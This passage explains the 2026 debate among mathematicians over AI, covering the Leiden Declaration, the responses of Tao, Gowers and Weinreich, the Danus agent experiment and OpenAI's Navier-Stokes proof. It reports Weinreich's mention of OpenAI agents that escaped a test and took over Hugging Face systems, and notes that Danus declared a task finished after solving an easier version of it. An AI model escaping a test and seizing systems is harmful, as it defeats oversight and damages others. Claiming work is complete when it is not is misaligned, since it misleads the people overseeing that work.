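On 2 June 2026 Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and fourteen colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which awards the Fields Medal, endorsed the 11-page text. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology traces the idea for it to a pub in Cambridge, according to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met for a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Portegies convened a working group of sixteen, who spent eight months on the text. Rodrigo Ochigame, a Leiden anthropologist and co-author, told Scientific American for *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that he had never known so much debate over so short a text.

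According to the Leiden Declaration, mathematicians want proofs to give certainty and to explain why a result is true, and AI threatens these values. AI systems can produce arguments that look right but aren't, and a formal proof can also mislead if someone has mistranslated the statement into formal language. Referees then have more to check. Scientific American reported that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. On the declaration's *Signatories* page, a signatory at the University of Alaska Fairbanks also described growing numbers of submissions and blamed language models for much of the increase. Neither gave figures. The unit distance proof is a poor example of this threat, because it was correct and experts could check it quickly.

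It is a better example of lost attribution. Mathematicians attach results to named authors, who get the credit and are responsible for the mistakes. Models trained on the published literature often reproduce its ideas without naming the source, as Wood complained. Alper and colleagues add that developers obtained much of this literature under licences not written with AI in mind, or by breaking copyright.

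The authors also want anyone with the right expertise to be able to check a result and judge its importance without proprietary equipment. AI companies often announce results in press releases and blog posts, timed to suit the market. Portegies's example was AlphaProof, whose methods appeared in a journal more than a year after Google DeepMind announced its Olympiad results. In a New York Times interview quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Ochigame said OpenAI had "disclosed nothing" about its methods, prompts, training data or computing. This was a little too harsh, since OpenAI had released the proof, an abridged record of the model's reasoning, and results on how often its models solved the problem with varying amounts of computing. But nobody outside the company could run the model.

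Other passages are about money and careers. If committees start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, people who lack access to the best models or refuse to use them will be at a disadvantage in hiring and funding. If companies pay for more of the research, mathematicians may choose problems because a machine can solve them. University budgets are tight, so researchers would negotiate with those companies from a weak position. Alper and colleagues write that the threats often "disproportionately affect students and early-career mathematicians", but they do not explain how. Short contracts are one likely reason, since a postdoc can't wait several years to see what happens.

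The Leiden Declaration asks individual mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness, look for earlier work that the AI left out, and give credit only to people. It also asks them to consider whether a smaller or non-commercial system would do, even if the result takes longer, and to withdraw from harmful work. It does not call for a ban, according to the press release printed by Silicon Reckoner (2026).

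The Leiden Declaration asks professional societies and funders to write rules for publishing and reviewing, insist on peer-reviewed outlets, and oppose the use of papers as training data without consent. It also asks them to support laboratories independent of industry and to get legal help for mathematicians who deal with companies. It asks governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing, and companies that work with mathematicians to follow academic standards and let employees speak openly about company policy. The declaration concedes that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, so its requests to companies depend on goodwill, as the sphere-packing settlement did.

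The declaration's best-known line, "Don't believe the hype", advised governments not to base policy on press releases. Many headlines presented it as a verdict on what AI could do, and that verdict was out of date within months. The Leiden Declaration had said that it reflected the technology of May 2026.

### Who signed

Newspapers gave different numbers of signatories, mainly because the list kept growing. On launch day the news agency AFP counted over 150 professors, in a report carried by The Star as *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. About a week later Cursor reported more than 1,500 signatures. In June, Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026) and Johnson's (2026) Washington Post article of 14 June, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, both gave more than 2,300. On 13 November the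 declaration's *Signatories* page showed 4,443, a total that includes undergraduates, physicists, data scientists and at least one actuary as well as research mathematicians.

The supporters disagreed widely about AI. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, called the declaration "wonderful" in a statement for the press release that Silicon Reckoner printed. He thinks the goal of research is human understanding, which needs a community of human mathematicians. He compared mathematical ideas to children, who need years of care. He would not want AI to educate his children, so he develops his ideas without it and avoids reading AI-generated text as much as he can.

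Steven Strogatz of Cornell University was more hopeful, and wrote in the same press release that AI could become "a powerful partner in mathematical discovery". Buzzard also signed, and said that colleagues should find the sudden interest of tech companies in their work "quite striking". The week before the launch, OpenAI had posted a video in which Tao praised its products' potential for research. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the declaration, told AFP that it was "not healthy" to keep treating Tao as the voice of mathematics.

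Scholze and Strogatz could both support the declaration because it lets each mathematician decide whether to use AI and asks mostly for honesty about it. But according to Leiden University, some critics thought the authors should have embraced the technology, and others thought they had not gone far enough.

### Gowers's reasons for not signing

Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration. In a blog post of 26 July, *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he explained that he agreed with most of the text and was glad it existed, but felt less certain than its authors about several points.

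His main doubt was about credit. He imagined AI systems that read the literature, solve its open problems, formalise the solutions and explain them well to anyone who asks. Nobody would be left to take credit or responsibility, but he could not see why that alone made such a future worth resisting. He accepted that it would take much of the fun out of mathematics, but he was uneasy about telling the world to do mathematics the hard way because a few people enjoy it. He suggested that theorems might then need owners no more than stars do. The Leiden Declaration had asked colleagues to "affirm the humanity of authorship", and he did not know what this meant for the unit distance problem. He thought it right that nobody had credited its solution to a person. Harris replied in August, on his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, that deciding who counts as an author is a political choice, and that he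 read the passage that way.

Gowers also disagreed about publishing. Nearly every paper appears on arXiv before it reaches a journal, so a clause in a journal contract would keep very little out of the training data. Mathematicians are delighted when other people learn from their papers, and he asked what right they lose when a machine does so. This comparison leaves out money, which was part of Wang's worry. Gowers had long disliked the journal system, and would see it as a benefit if large numbers of AI papers made the system unsustainable. He was less worried than the authors about wrong proofs, because he had just used Aristotle to formalise a complicated paper without knowing any Lean.

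Gowers most feared the loss of mathematical culture. If a pandemic killed every mathematician, the literature would survive but nobody would know what to do with it, and rebuilding a tradition would take decades. AI could have the same effect more slowly if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. To prevent this, he proposed that if one person gets a model to solve an important problem from a single prompt and another works to digest and explain the proof, the second should get most of the credit. This would correct the bias against exposition that Thurston and Bessis described. He then challenged his own proposal by asking why a later model could not write the ideal textbook for each reader.

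He was "not necessarily too worried" about disruption to hiring and funding, since he thought the existing system gave too much to a few people, himself included. That view is easier to hold with a permanent post. Young people are currently willing to spend those years becoming experts because credit for theorems leads to jobs. If that credit disappears before committees start to reward digestion, the culture that Gowers wants to protect could lose its recruits in the meantime.

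He had twice seen GPT-5.6 Pro solve, from a single prompt, a problem that he and much younger collaborators had thought hard about. This unsettled him, though he was also pleased to see the problems solved. He would have preferred slower progress but saw no practical way to get it.

### The charge of self-interest

Siobhan Roberts of the New York Times asked the authors whether people might see them as "circling the wagons" to save an outdated profession. Harris reprints the question and Ochigame's answer in the June post *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*. Ochigame did not think any technology would make mathematics obsolete. He worried that a few corporations might impose an impoverished view of mathematics and thereby destroy the institutions that support it, when science was already under political attack.

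Harris objected to press descriptions of the declaration as a "public cry for help" and a "very worried document". He thought that at least some of the authors were driven by outrage at how companies build and use AI systems, and that calling this outrage fear was a way to neutralise it. He also denied that the unit distance result had provoked the declaration. The authors had been discussing release dates for over a month, and none of them knew about OpenAI's announcement in advance.

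The timing supports Harris, since the project began eight months before the disproof. The recommendations also support him, because they don't include more posts, longer contracts or any protection from competition with AI, which a campaign to save jobs would probably include. But Harris cannot speak for thousands of signatories, some of whom sounded afraid. One student wrote on the *Signatories* page that the reasons for joining the field had seemed to be "slowly eroding away". A graduate in Madrid feared that corporations would "dispose of us" once there was no more money to be made.

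David Bachman, a mathematics professor, made a more serious version of the charge in *The Leiden Declaration*. He argued that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. Grants, tenure and promotion depend on credit, so a demand for proper attribution also protects the way mathematicians get ahead. He saw a risk of putting individual credit before progress. He also doubted that the demand could succeed, even if AI companies were honest. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not the results behind those. As more AI-generated proofs come between new work and its human origins, the human names will drop out of the references. He wanted mathematicians to develop new forms of recognition and new standards for tenure.

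Bachman is right that attribution serves careers, but it also lets readers trace an idea and check it, and lets a committee find out who had it. Self-interest and good practice both support attribution, so the signatories' motives have little bearing on whether they are right. His point about citations is harder to answer, and the declaration does not propose a remedy.

Harris's post also describes what he considers a real panic among mathematicians. In October 1994 the physicist Edward Witten lectured on a new equation that made a difficult area of geometry much easier. In three weeks, mathematicians redid and extended about ten years of results. By Arthur Jaffe's account, which Harris quotes, young mathematicians "fearful of the collapse of their careers" worked night after night to announce results minutes before a rival. Harris tells the story to show that the field has survived such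 shocks. But anyone who heard about the 1994 equation could use it the same day, while in May 2026 only OpenAI could use the model that had solved the unit distance problem.

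## The summer 2026 debate over using or refusing AI

In the summer of 2026, the argument among mathematicians moved from whether AI could do research to whether they should use it. In early May, Geordie Williamson of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute began preparing a public lecture for the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is held every four years and met in Philadelphia that July. He felt he needed several slides to persuade colleagues that language models could sometimes be useful. Four months later, in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), he found it incredible that he had thought this necessary.

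### The congress in Philadelphia

On 20 July, three days before the Fields Medal ceremony, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the example. The paper also confirms the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. Howlett (2026) judges in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that such a result would have been enough a few months earlier to win a young mathematician a tenure-track job.

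Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal on 23 July and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. He had told Quanta Magazine that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics "within two years" (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026). He had also stopped taking graduate students, because a conventional project might prepare them for a career that no longer existed. He loves solving hard problems before anyone else does, and he was not sure the work would mean enough to him once machines did it better. According to Plus Magazine (2026), he predicted at the end of his prize lecture that AI would also propose conjectures and insightful definitions. He said that some version of mathematics would be lost and that "it's ok to grieve that".

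Tsimerman bases his forecast on the trend in AI's abilities. Several mathematicians at the congress thought that AI would not be good at building theories, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Tsimerman replied that people had earlier said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research. Greg Burnham, who tests AI systems at Epoch AI, agreed that mathematicians often judge current models and ignore where they are heading, but he thought the evidence was equally consistent with models reaching a ceiling. The two-year forecast runs until mid-2028, so nobody can check it yet. Tsimerman remains a professor at Toronto while he is away, so he can return if he is wrong, but a student who gives up a doctorate because of the same forecast may find it hard to come back.

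Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same ceremony, expected AI to help mathematicians without replacing them. People would supply theories and frameworks, and AI would fill in technical details. As the models improved, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Mathematicians have adapted to automation this way before. Understanding AI quotes a 2014 book in which Jordan Ellenberg predicted that they would reclassify whatever a computer learned to do as computation and move on to something else. But Ellenberg made an exception for machines that completely surpassed human minds. Tsimerman is forecasting such machines, and the history of calculators offers no guidance for that case.

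In the congress's best-known public lecture, on 24 July, Terence Tao said that AI had caused "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". In the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he asks readers to assume that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks at a reasonable cost. He then asks what mathematicians want from research, rather than arguing about what AI can do.

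Tao's list of goals includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world and training young people. In the past, progress on one usually helped the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, which attracted students and eventually filled a textbook, so the profession could reward the solution and get the rest as well. He thinks AI will separate these goals. He cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. AI companies have financial reasons to pursue results they can count and advertise, and language models are good at producing work that looks right by whatever measure people apply.

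Tao compares this crisis to the one between about 1900 and 1930, when paradoxes in set theory forced mathematicians to write down the foundations of their subject. The rules they developed still work, and Tao expects the profession to emerge stronger again. His comparison gives some reason for confidence about ideas but less about jobs, since the paradoxes did not give universities a cheaper way to obtain theorems.

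### Proof digestion and the Jacobian counterexample

Tao says a solved problem has to go through five stages. Somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, and somebody writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb and accept it, and rework it into the standard theory that students learn. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, so he expects proofs to pile up before the later ones. The website that collects Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, and for many of them no expert has offered to vouch for the argument. Some submitters have said they aren't qualified to check their own submissions.

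Tao calls the work of the later stages proof digestion and wants the profession to give more credit for it and less for being first. He proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under this rule, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete even if Lean has verified it. Tao also warns against making proofs too smooth. As a young man he struggled through a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, covering it in frustrated notes, and learned how Bourgain thought. An AI-polished proof can present the hard step and the routine ones in the same tone, so the reader doesn't know where to slow down.

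The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches small regions. If this determinant is never zero, one can undo the map near any point. The conjecture was that one could then undo it everywhere, with another polynomial map. Fable's example acts on three numbers and has determinant −2 at every point, but it sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. The conjecture remains open for maps on two numbers.

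Anyone who knows some calculus can check this quickly, but the formula doesn't show why it works. Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that well over a thousand unwanted coefficients could have appeared in the determinant, but all of them vanish. Others soon found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote using as little algebraic geometry as he could.

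Tao begins by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor. Three different pairs of factors therefore give the same product, so one can't undo the multiplication everywhere. Tao then requires the root of the linear factor to differ from the roots of the quadratic. A small change in the cubic now moves each root only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to which factor and can therefore undo the multiplication locally.

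The two factors have five coefficients in total. Tao imposes two equations on these, which leaves a three-dimensional surface, and shows by calculation that a polynomial change of variables turns the surface into ordinary three-dimensional space. He calls this last step a miracle and admits that he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Readers of the post learn where the example comes from and which part of it is still mysterious, which they could not see from the original formula.

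Max Weinreich, an assistant professor at the City University of New York, used the same post to argue that digestion will not preserve a role for people. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), he writes that Tao had disclosed that the digest was "itself a report of AI-generated thoughts". Tao's disclosure was narrower than that. He wrote that he had discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several of the calculations. This does not show how many of the ideas began with the chatbot, but Tao did not say that they all had.

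Weinreich's broader worry stands without that post, because if a model can explain its own proofs well, digesting them becomes another task for the model, as Gowers had already suggested. Tao answers that acceptance by the community is inherently human, and that authors and their tools cannot speed it up by themselves. His argument leaves mathematicians a role but doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay them for it, and some younger researchers doubted that they wanted a job digesting a machine's proofs.

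### OpenAI's ten advances and the limits of AI

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented results from an unreleased version of its Astra model. They included new upper limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a proof of a conjecture about the volume of convex shapes, and solutions to three Erdős problems. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then wrote Lean versions. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, the units companies use to charge for AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this as the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid for without success.

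OpenAI's staff accepted responsibility for the correctness of the results, but the company argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced. The Leiden Declaration, which Tao recommends as a starting point, says that credit should belong only to people. Both rules are meant to promote honesty, but they lead to different conclusions when nobody outside the company contributed to the argument.

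One of the ten results was the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that finite ones cannot approximate. The proof connected two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly wrote a follow-up that simplified and extended it. In The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, Thom said that the problem-solving was very clever but that the new concepts had come from people working through the proof. Kun and Thom had spent years on the surrounding theory, and their follow-up was the kind of digestion Tao had hoped for.

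Thom's account fits a more general claim that the security technologist Bruce Schneier and a co-author made later in August. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), they sort AI's successes into counterexamples that a large search can find, such as the Jacobian example, and new uses of known techniques, such as the unit distance disproof. They had not yet seen an AI system build a substantial new theory to solve a problem, and they thought experienced mathematicians were still far more capable overall, though they guessed that this would change "sooner rather than later". Their evidence was a few months of published successes, which is enough to describe that summer's models but of little help in planning a career.

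Stronger claims about AI's limits soon failed. In August, an overview by The Decoder said the remaining million-dollar Millennium Prize problems were as far beyond AI's reach as they were beyond people's. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. Solving a famous problem does not by itself show that a system has built a new theory, so the result does not refute Schneier's narrower claim. Individual mathematicians also revised their views. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the French Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August he said the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

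### Litt's worst case

About 40 mathematicians spent a day at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in early August to discuss what people would do once AI was better than they were at research. Tsimerman helped to organise the meeting, where Daniel Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". It described a future in which AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has much reason to employ human experts, and human mathematical expertise disappears. Litt thought this outcome was unlikely, but he told The Washington Post that mathematicians urgently needed to adapt.

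In the spring, Litt was cheerful about an imagined library that already held every proof. The machines in his August scenario need be no more capable than that library, but the scenario drops the spring essay's assumption that someone would keep paying the readers. Kirwin Hampshire did not find the library consoling even with its readers still there. In a late July essay that The Decoder quotes, he asks why anyone would make an author keep writing in a building that already contains every possible masterpiece. For him, creating new mathematics is close to a religious experience, and appreciating a machine's proof is no substitute.

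Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher and co-organiser, described other futures the group had discussed. Mathematics might become more like software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or like physics, with AI models in the role of particle accelerators. It might also resemble museum curation, with people choosing among AI's discoveries. No estimates support these analogies, and the last one suggests a much smaller profession. Bryna Kra, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration and also attended, argued that a proof nobody understands never becomes part of the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood said that the best models still explained the easy parts at length and hurried through the hard ones. This gives human explainers an advantage only as long as the models keep doing it.

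### The Danus experiment

Weinreich opens his case for refusing AI with an experiment that got much less press than the Jacobian counterexample. Ronnie Cheng had written a paper on matroids, abstract structures that record which vectors in a collection are independent of each other. Some matroids come from actual vectors, and these have geometric spaces attached to them. A basic feature of each space is its tangent bundle, which describes the directions in which one can move from each point. Cheng had constructed a counterpart to the tangent bundle for every matroid. Before posting the paper, Cheng and Shurui Liu gave the same problem to several AI systems without showing them the solution. They describe the outcome in *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications* (2026).

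The system that solved it, Danus, is a team of AI agents. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares it to a research group. A main agent divides up the work, and several worker agents try to prove small statements. A separate verifier checks each proof, and only statements that pass go into a shared record, which also stores what each one depends on. Plans, counterexamples and dead ends go into a different shared memory, so that workers can learn from them without treating them as true. The main agent can't add to the record of proved statements itself. Danus stops when the original problem appears in that record, and the main agent writes a paper.

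The run lasted from 14 to 18 June and used seven workers and about 50 hours of active computing. Danus recorded 3,157 verified statements, of which 664 supported the final theorem. The researchers gave it operational instructions, such as asking for a summary, and intervened once on the mathematics. Danus had declared the task finished after solving a version that allowed fractions, and they pointed out that they wanted whole numbers. They partly blamed their own prompt, which used one symbol for both versions. Danus then solved the intended problem.

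The researchers checked the manuscript and found it hard to read. One lemma lacked a valid proof, although the main agent had used the verifier to revise the draft. The lemma was true, and Cheng's own paper contained a short proof of it. *Danus* (2026), the technical report on the system, adds that turning the verified statements into prose had introduced new errors, which the system then had to correct section by section.

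The experiment is good evidence that an AI system could produce most of an ordinary research paper by the middle of 2026. It is better controlled than most company announcements, because the researchers published the prompt and a record of what they did. But it covers only one problem, and Cheng, who had already solved it, knew exactly what to ask for. Finding the right statement can take as long as proving it. Danus had not seen the new result, but it built on recent papers by other people and on an earlier preprint of Cheng's that dealt with a special case. Its ability to build on earlier work is uncomfortable for anyone whose next paper follows naturally from the last one, as a doctoral student's second paper often does.

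### Weinreich's case for refusing AI

Weinreich wrote his first draft between 24 July and 1 August. He expected that AI would soon be able to write the sequel to any paper, but argued that this would not advance mathematics. In his view, mathematicians value solving problems more than having the solutions, and a paper matters because it certifies that its author did the work and understood it. As evidence, he says that mathematicians are invited to speak about whatever they proved last, regardless of its importance, and that they prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because it keeps people busy.

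These habits are real, but they have other explanations. Speakers present a recent theorem, for example, because that is what they have to report. Weinreich credits Thurston with the view that practising mathematics is an end in itself. In the passage Tao quotes, however, Thurston judges work by whether it helps people think more clearly about mathematics, which a well-explained AI proof could do.

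Weinreich's argument about writing is stronger. He thinks people understand best the mathematics they have written up themselves, and as evidence he invites readers to compare it with papers they have only refereed. If he is right, a profession that digests machine proofs will understand less than one that writes its own, and Tao's plan of moving credit to digestion cannot make up for the loss. The claim is plausible, but neither side cites a study that tests it. Bourgain's paper is a small piece of evidence against him, since Tao learned a great deal by reading it, though Tao was also becoming a researcher who would write his own papers.

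The same flood of papers would also overwhelm referees, whom editors already struggle to find. Weinreich expects checking AI-generated work to be too boring to carry much prestige, though Tao hopes otherwise. Companies would then offer to automate refereeing as well. Mathematicians would then be like a chess novice, Weinreich says, who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of either one win or two draws without understanding either game.

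Weinreich also doubts that universities would keep hiring professors to type prompts, or that mathematicians could persuade politicians to fund them. The second fear has some support. Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that proposed moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Weinreich further argues that AI companies are recklessly risking everyone's safety, citing a group of OpenAI agents that escaped a test and took over computer systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Mathematical breakthroughs make such companies look good, he argues, so mathematicians who supply those breakthroughs would share the blame for a disaster.

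This safety argument would hold even if AI were excellent for mathematics, but it will not persuade readers who think the companies' risks are acceptable. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, relies on it even more heavily in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*. Chu concedes that mathematicians would make less progress without AI and calls this the best objection to refusing it, but argues that the ethical reasons outweigh the progress. As for what taxpayers get, Chu argues that the public gains little from most theorems and a good deal from having people who can teach calculus and train problem-solvers.

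Weinreich calls Tao and Tsimerman determinists because he reads both as assuming that mathematicians will have to use AI to keep up. The label doesn't fit Tao well. In the lecture, he said that mathematicians should decide where to use AI and "should not let external actors define" the rules, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He would tightly restrict its use in training young mathematicians. He also told New Scientist that his colleagues had to organise and become activists, and that the profession needed to overhaul its culture by the end of the year, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Tao and Weinreich agree that mathematicians have a choice, but disagree about whether to accept AI-generated proofs at all.

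Weinreich wants every department to set up a committee on AI. He suggests that departments write anti-AI policies for student work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. He would also replace authorship with co-ownership of ideas. Anyone who could show that they understood a paper as well as an author would, even years after publication, could claim co-ownership, and journals would decide how to test that understanding. Explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can take as long as a graduate course, but he thinks people who no longer write papers will have the time.

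Co-ownership would reward the work that Tao calls digestion without requiring anyone to give up AI. A postdoc who had mastered a difficult proof would have something to show a hiring committee. Its weakness is that the same experts who lack time to referee would have to examine every claimant. The proposals for AI-free work are hard to enforce, because no one can tell from a finished proof whether its author asked a chatbot for the main idea. A hiring committee filling a reserved post would face the same difficulty. Chu admits that people can lie about using AI, that those who abstain will lose out to those who don't, and that a worldwide ban is unlikely to work. Weinreich received about 150 emails in the six weeks after he circulated the essay, and some of the senders helped him form the Association for Human Mathematics.

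### Barak and Avigad on what mathematics is for

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, replied to Weinreich in *Math after AI*, a post on his blog, Windows on Theory. He thinks total refusal suits a view of mathematics as an art. But he points out that Archimedes, Newton and Gauss cared deeply about applications, and argues that anyone who does cannot ignore a useful discovery just because a machine made it. He also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that someone else found with AI. Weinreich's essay does not address this. Other researchers have written papers that build on the unit distance disproof, so a strict rule would soon cut its followers off from parts of the literature.

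Barak expects society to go on needing mathematicians, partly as teachers. He notes that research has been funded in many ways, from royal patronage to tenure, and thinks the arrangements can change again. This history shows that mathematics can survive a change of funding, but the number of posts could still fall, since the patrons he lists supported very few people.

He also believes that people will be able to understand what AI discovers. Humans have always coped with complexity by inventing abstractions, which is why undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics. He expects AI to compress its findings in the same way, even if readers no longer follow every step. But in his examples, people who wanted to understand the subject developed the abstractions over decades or centuries. Tao considers this reworking the slowest stage and the one AI can speed up least. Barak's optimism therefore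 depends on AI becoming good at a task it had shown little ability to do by that summer.

Jeremy Avigad, who had warned in March that demand for mathematicians' teaching might collapse, was more hopeful in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (24 August 2026). The people he talks to worry less about jobs than about losing the pleasure of thinking, because it is hard to struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. He says mathematicians don't compete with AI any more than drivers compete with their cars. That comparison works for someone who can choose what to work on, but two postdocs applying for the same job compete with each other, and one may have better AI tools.

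Avigad complains mainly that language models have crowded out other kinds of AI. Neural networks can find patterns in mathematical data, and other programs can search for objects with special properties or solve systems of constraints. Companies have spent billions of dollars getting language models to prove theorems, far more than anyone has spent on the other tools. He concedes that the alternatives have been far less successful, so his argument for them depends on what they might do with more attention. Most of all, he fears that engineers and scientists will stop looking to mathematics for understanding and ask AI instead.

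Avigad also describes early-career researchers whom the profession had already failed. They learned to build formal libraries and train neural networks for mathematics, but had to publish in computer science venues because no others would take the work. Those publications "count for nothing on job applications", he writes, so many of these researchers left for AI companies. Avigad knows such people well but gives no numbers. If his account is right, mathematics departments were turning people away for using AI shortly before Weinreich asked them to reserve jobs for people who don't use it.

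### Working with and without AI

Mathematicians who used AI every day mostly described less dramatic effects than either side of this argument did. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken weeks. The Decoder quotes him as saying that, in his area, the best models are at least as good as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student". He meant this as praise, and felt more like a conductor than a whole orchestra. The comparison is less encouraging for PhD students, who learn research partly by doing routine work for a supervisor.

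Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, was the heaviest AI user among the more than 20 mathematicians Understanding AI met at the congress. He pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex, which he uses to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts. He decides on the project and methods first, and wants the model to help him develop his own ideas faster. Miek Messerschmidt of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg gave Claude a problem that had stumped him, and it found a solution within 30 minutes. He told Coda Story that he was relieved to leave a dead end but disconcerted by the speed. Both accounts are self-reports by people who chose to use the tools, and neither measures whether they understood more mathematics as a result. But they show that a researcher could hand over a good deal of work and still feel in charge of it.

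Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University in Australia, worked both with and without AI within a few weeks and described the experience in the Monash Lens article *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* Her colleague Saul Freedman objected to AI on environmental and social grounds, so they worked together entirely without it. They settled the semiregularity problem, a question about highly symmetric networks that had been the subject of dozens of papers over several decades. Two other colleagues then told Lee that they had tried to solve it with language models and failed.

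The other collaboration began with an email from Aluna Rizzoli. Lee and several co-authors had spent more than two years looking for an object connected with the Monster group, an enormous structure in the theory of symmetry. Rizzoli had found it in 43 hours of computing, using a method that ChatGPT had generated by extending an existing algorithm. Lee thinks her team would have needed months to develop that extension. Rizzoli could have published alone and scooped them, and the rules of priority did not discourage this, but he invited them to write the paper with him.

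## The Navier–Stokes credit dispute, September 2026

Rizzoli avoided a dispute by inviting the people he had overtaken to be his co-authors. In September 2026 OpenAI solved a far more famous problem that two mathematicians had been working to solve. It also offered to share the credit, but the talks ended in a public quarrel.

### The problem and the proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. They treat the fluid as a continuous substance and ignore its molecules. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

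∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side shows what causes it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call a blow-up or singularity. The answer was not obvious, because friction tends to even out differences in speed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

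On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a blow-up can happen, meaning that the fluid's velocity becomes infinite. A smooth force f sets a fluid at rest moving, and the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The vortex's core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. The hard part is keeping f smooth. Any velocity that becomes infinite can be made to fit the equation by letting f be whatever balances it, but the terms that describe the motion become enormous and must cancel almost exactly for f to stay smooth.

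OpenAI produced the proof with an unreleased model, which it ran as groups of software agents that could exchange messages, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and the proof was finished 88 hours after the first agents were launched. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. According to Gamburd, the proof is 166 pages long and the Lean version has 616,000 lines, about forty times as many as for the unit distance disproof. When he wrote, soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole proof. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. TVP World reports that under the Clay Institute's rules, a solution must be published and then survive at least two years of scrutiny before the institute considers an award.

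The official problem can be settled by proving any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, while C and D allow a force and say that some flow breaks down. OpenAI proved C and D. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists had been working on the problem without a force, and that three mathematicians proved within ten days that OpenAI's method can never settle that version. The Chicago mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that "the Clay problem is settled" but the main problem is not.

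### A doctoral thesis behind both results

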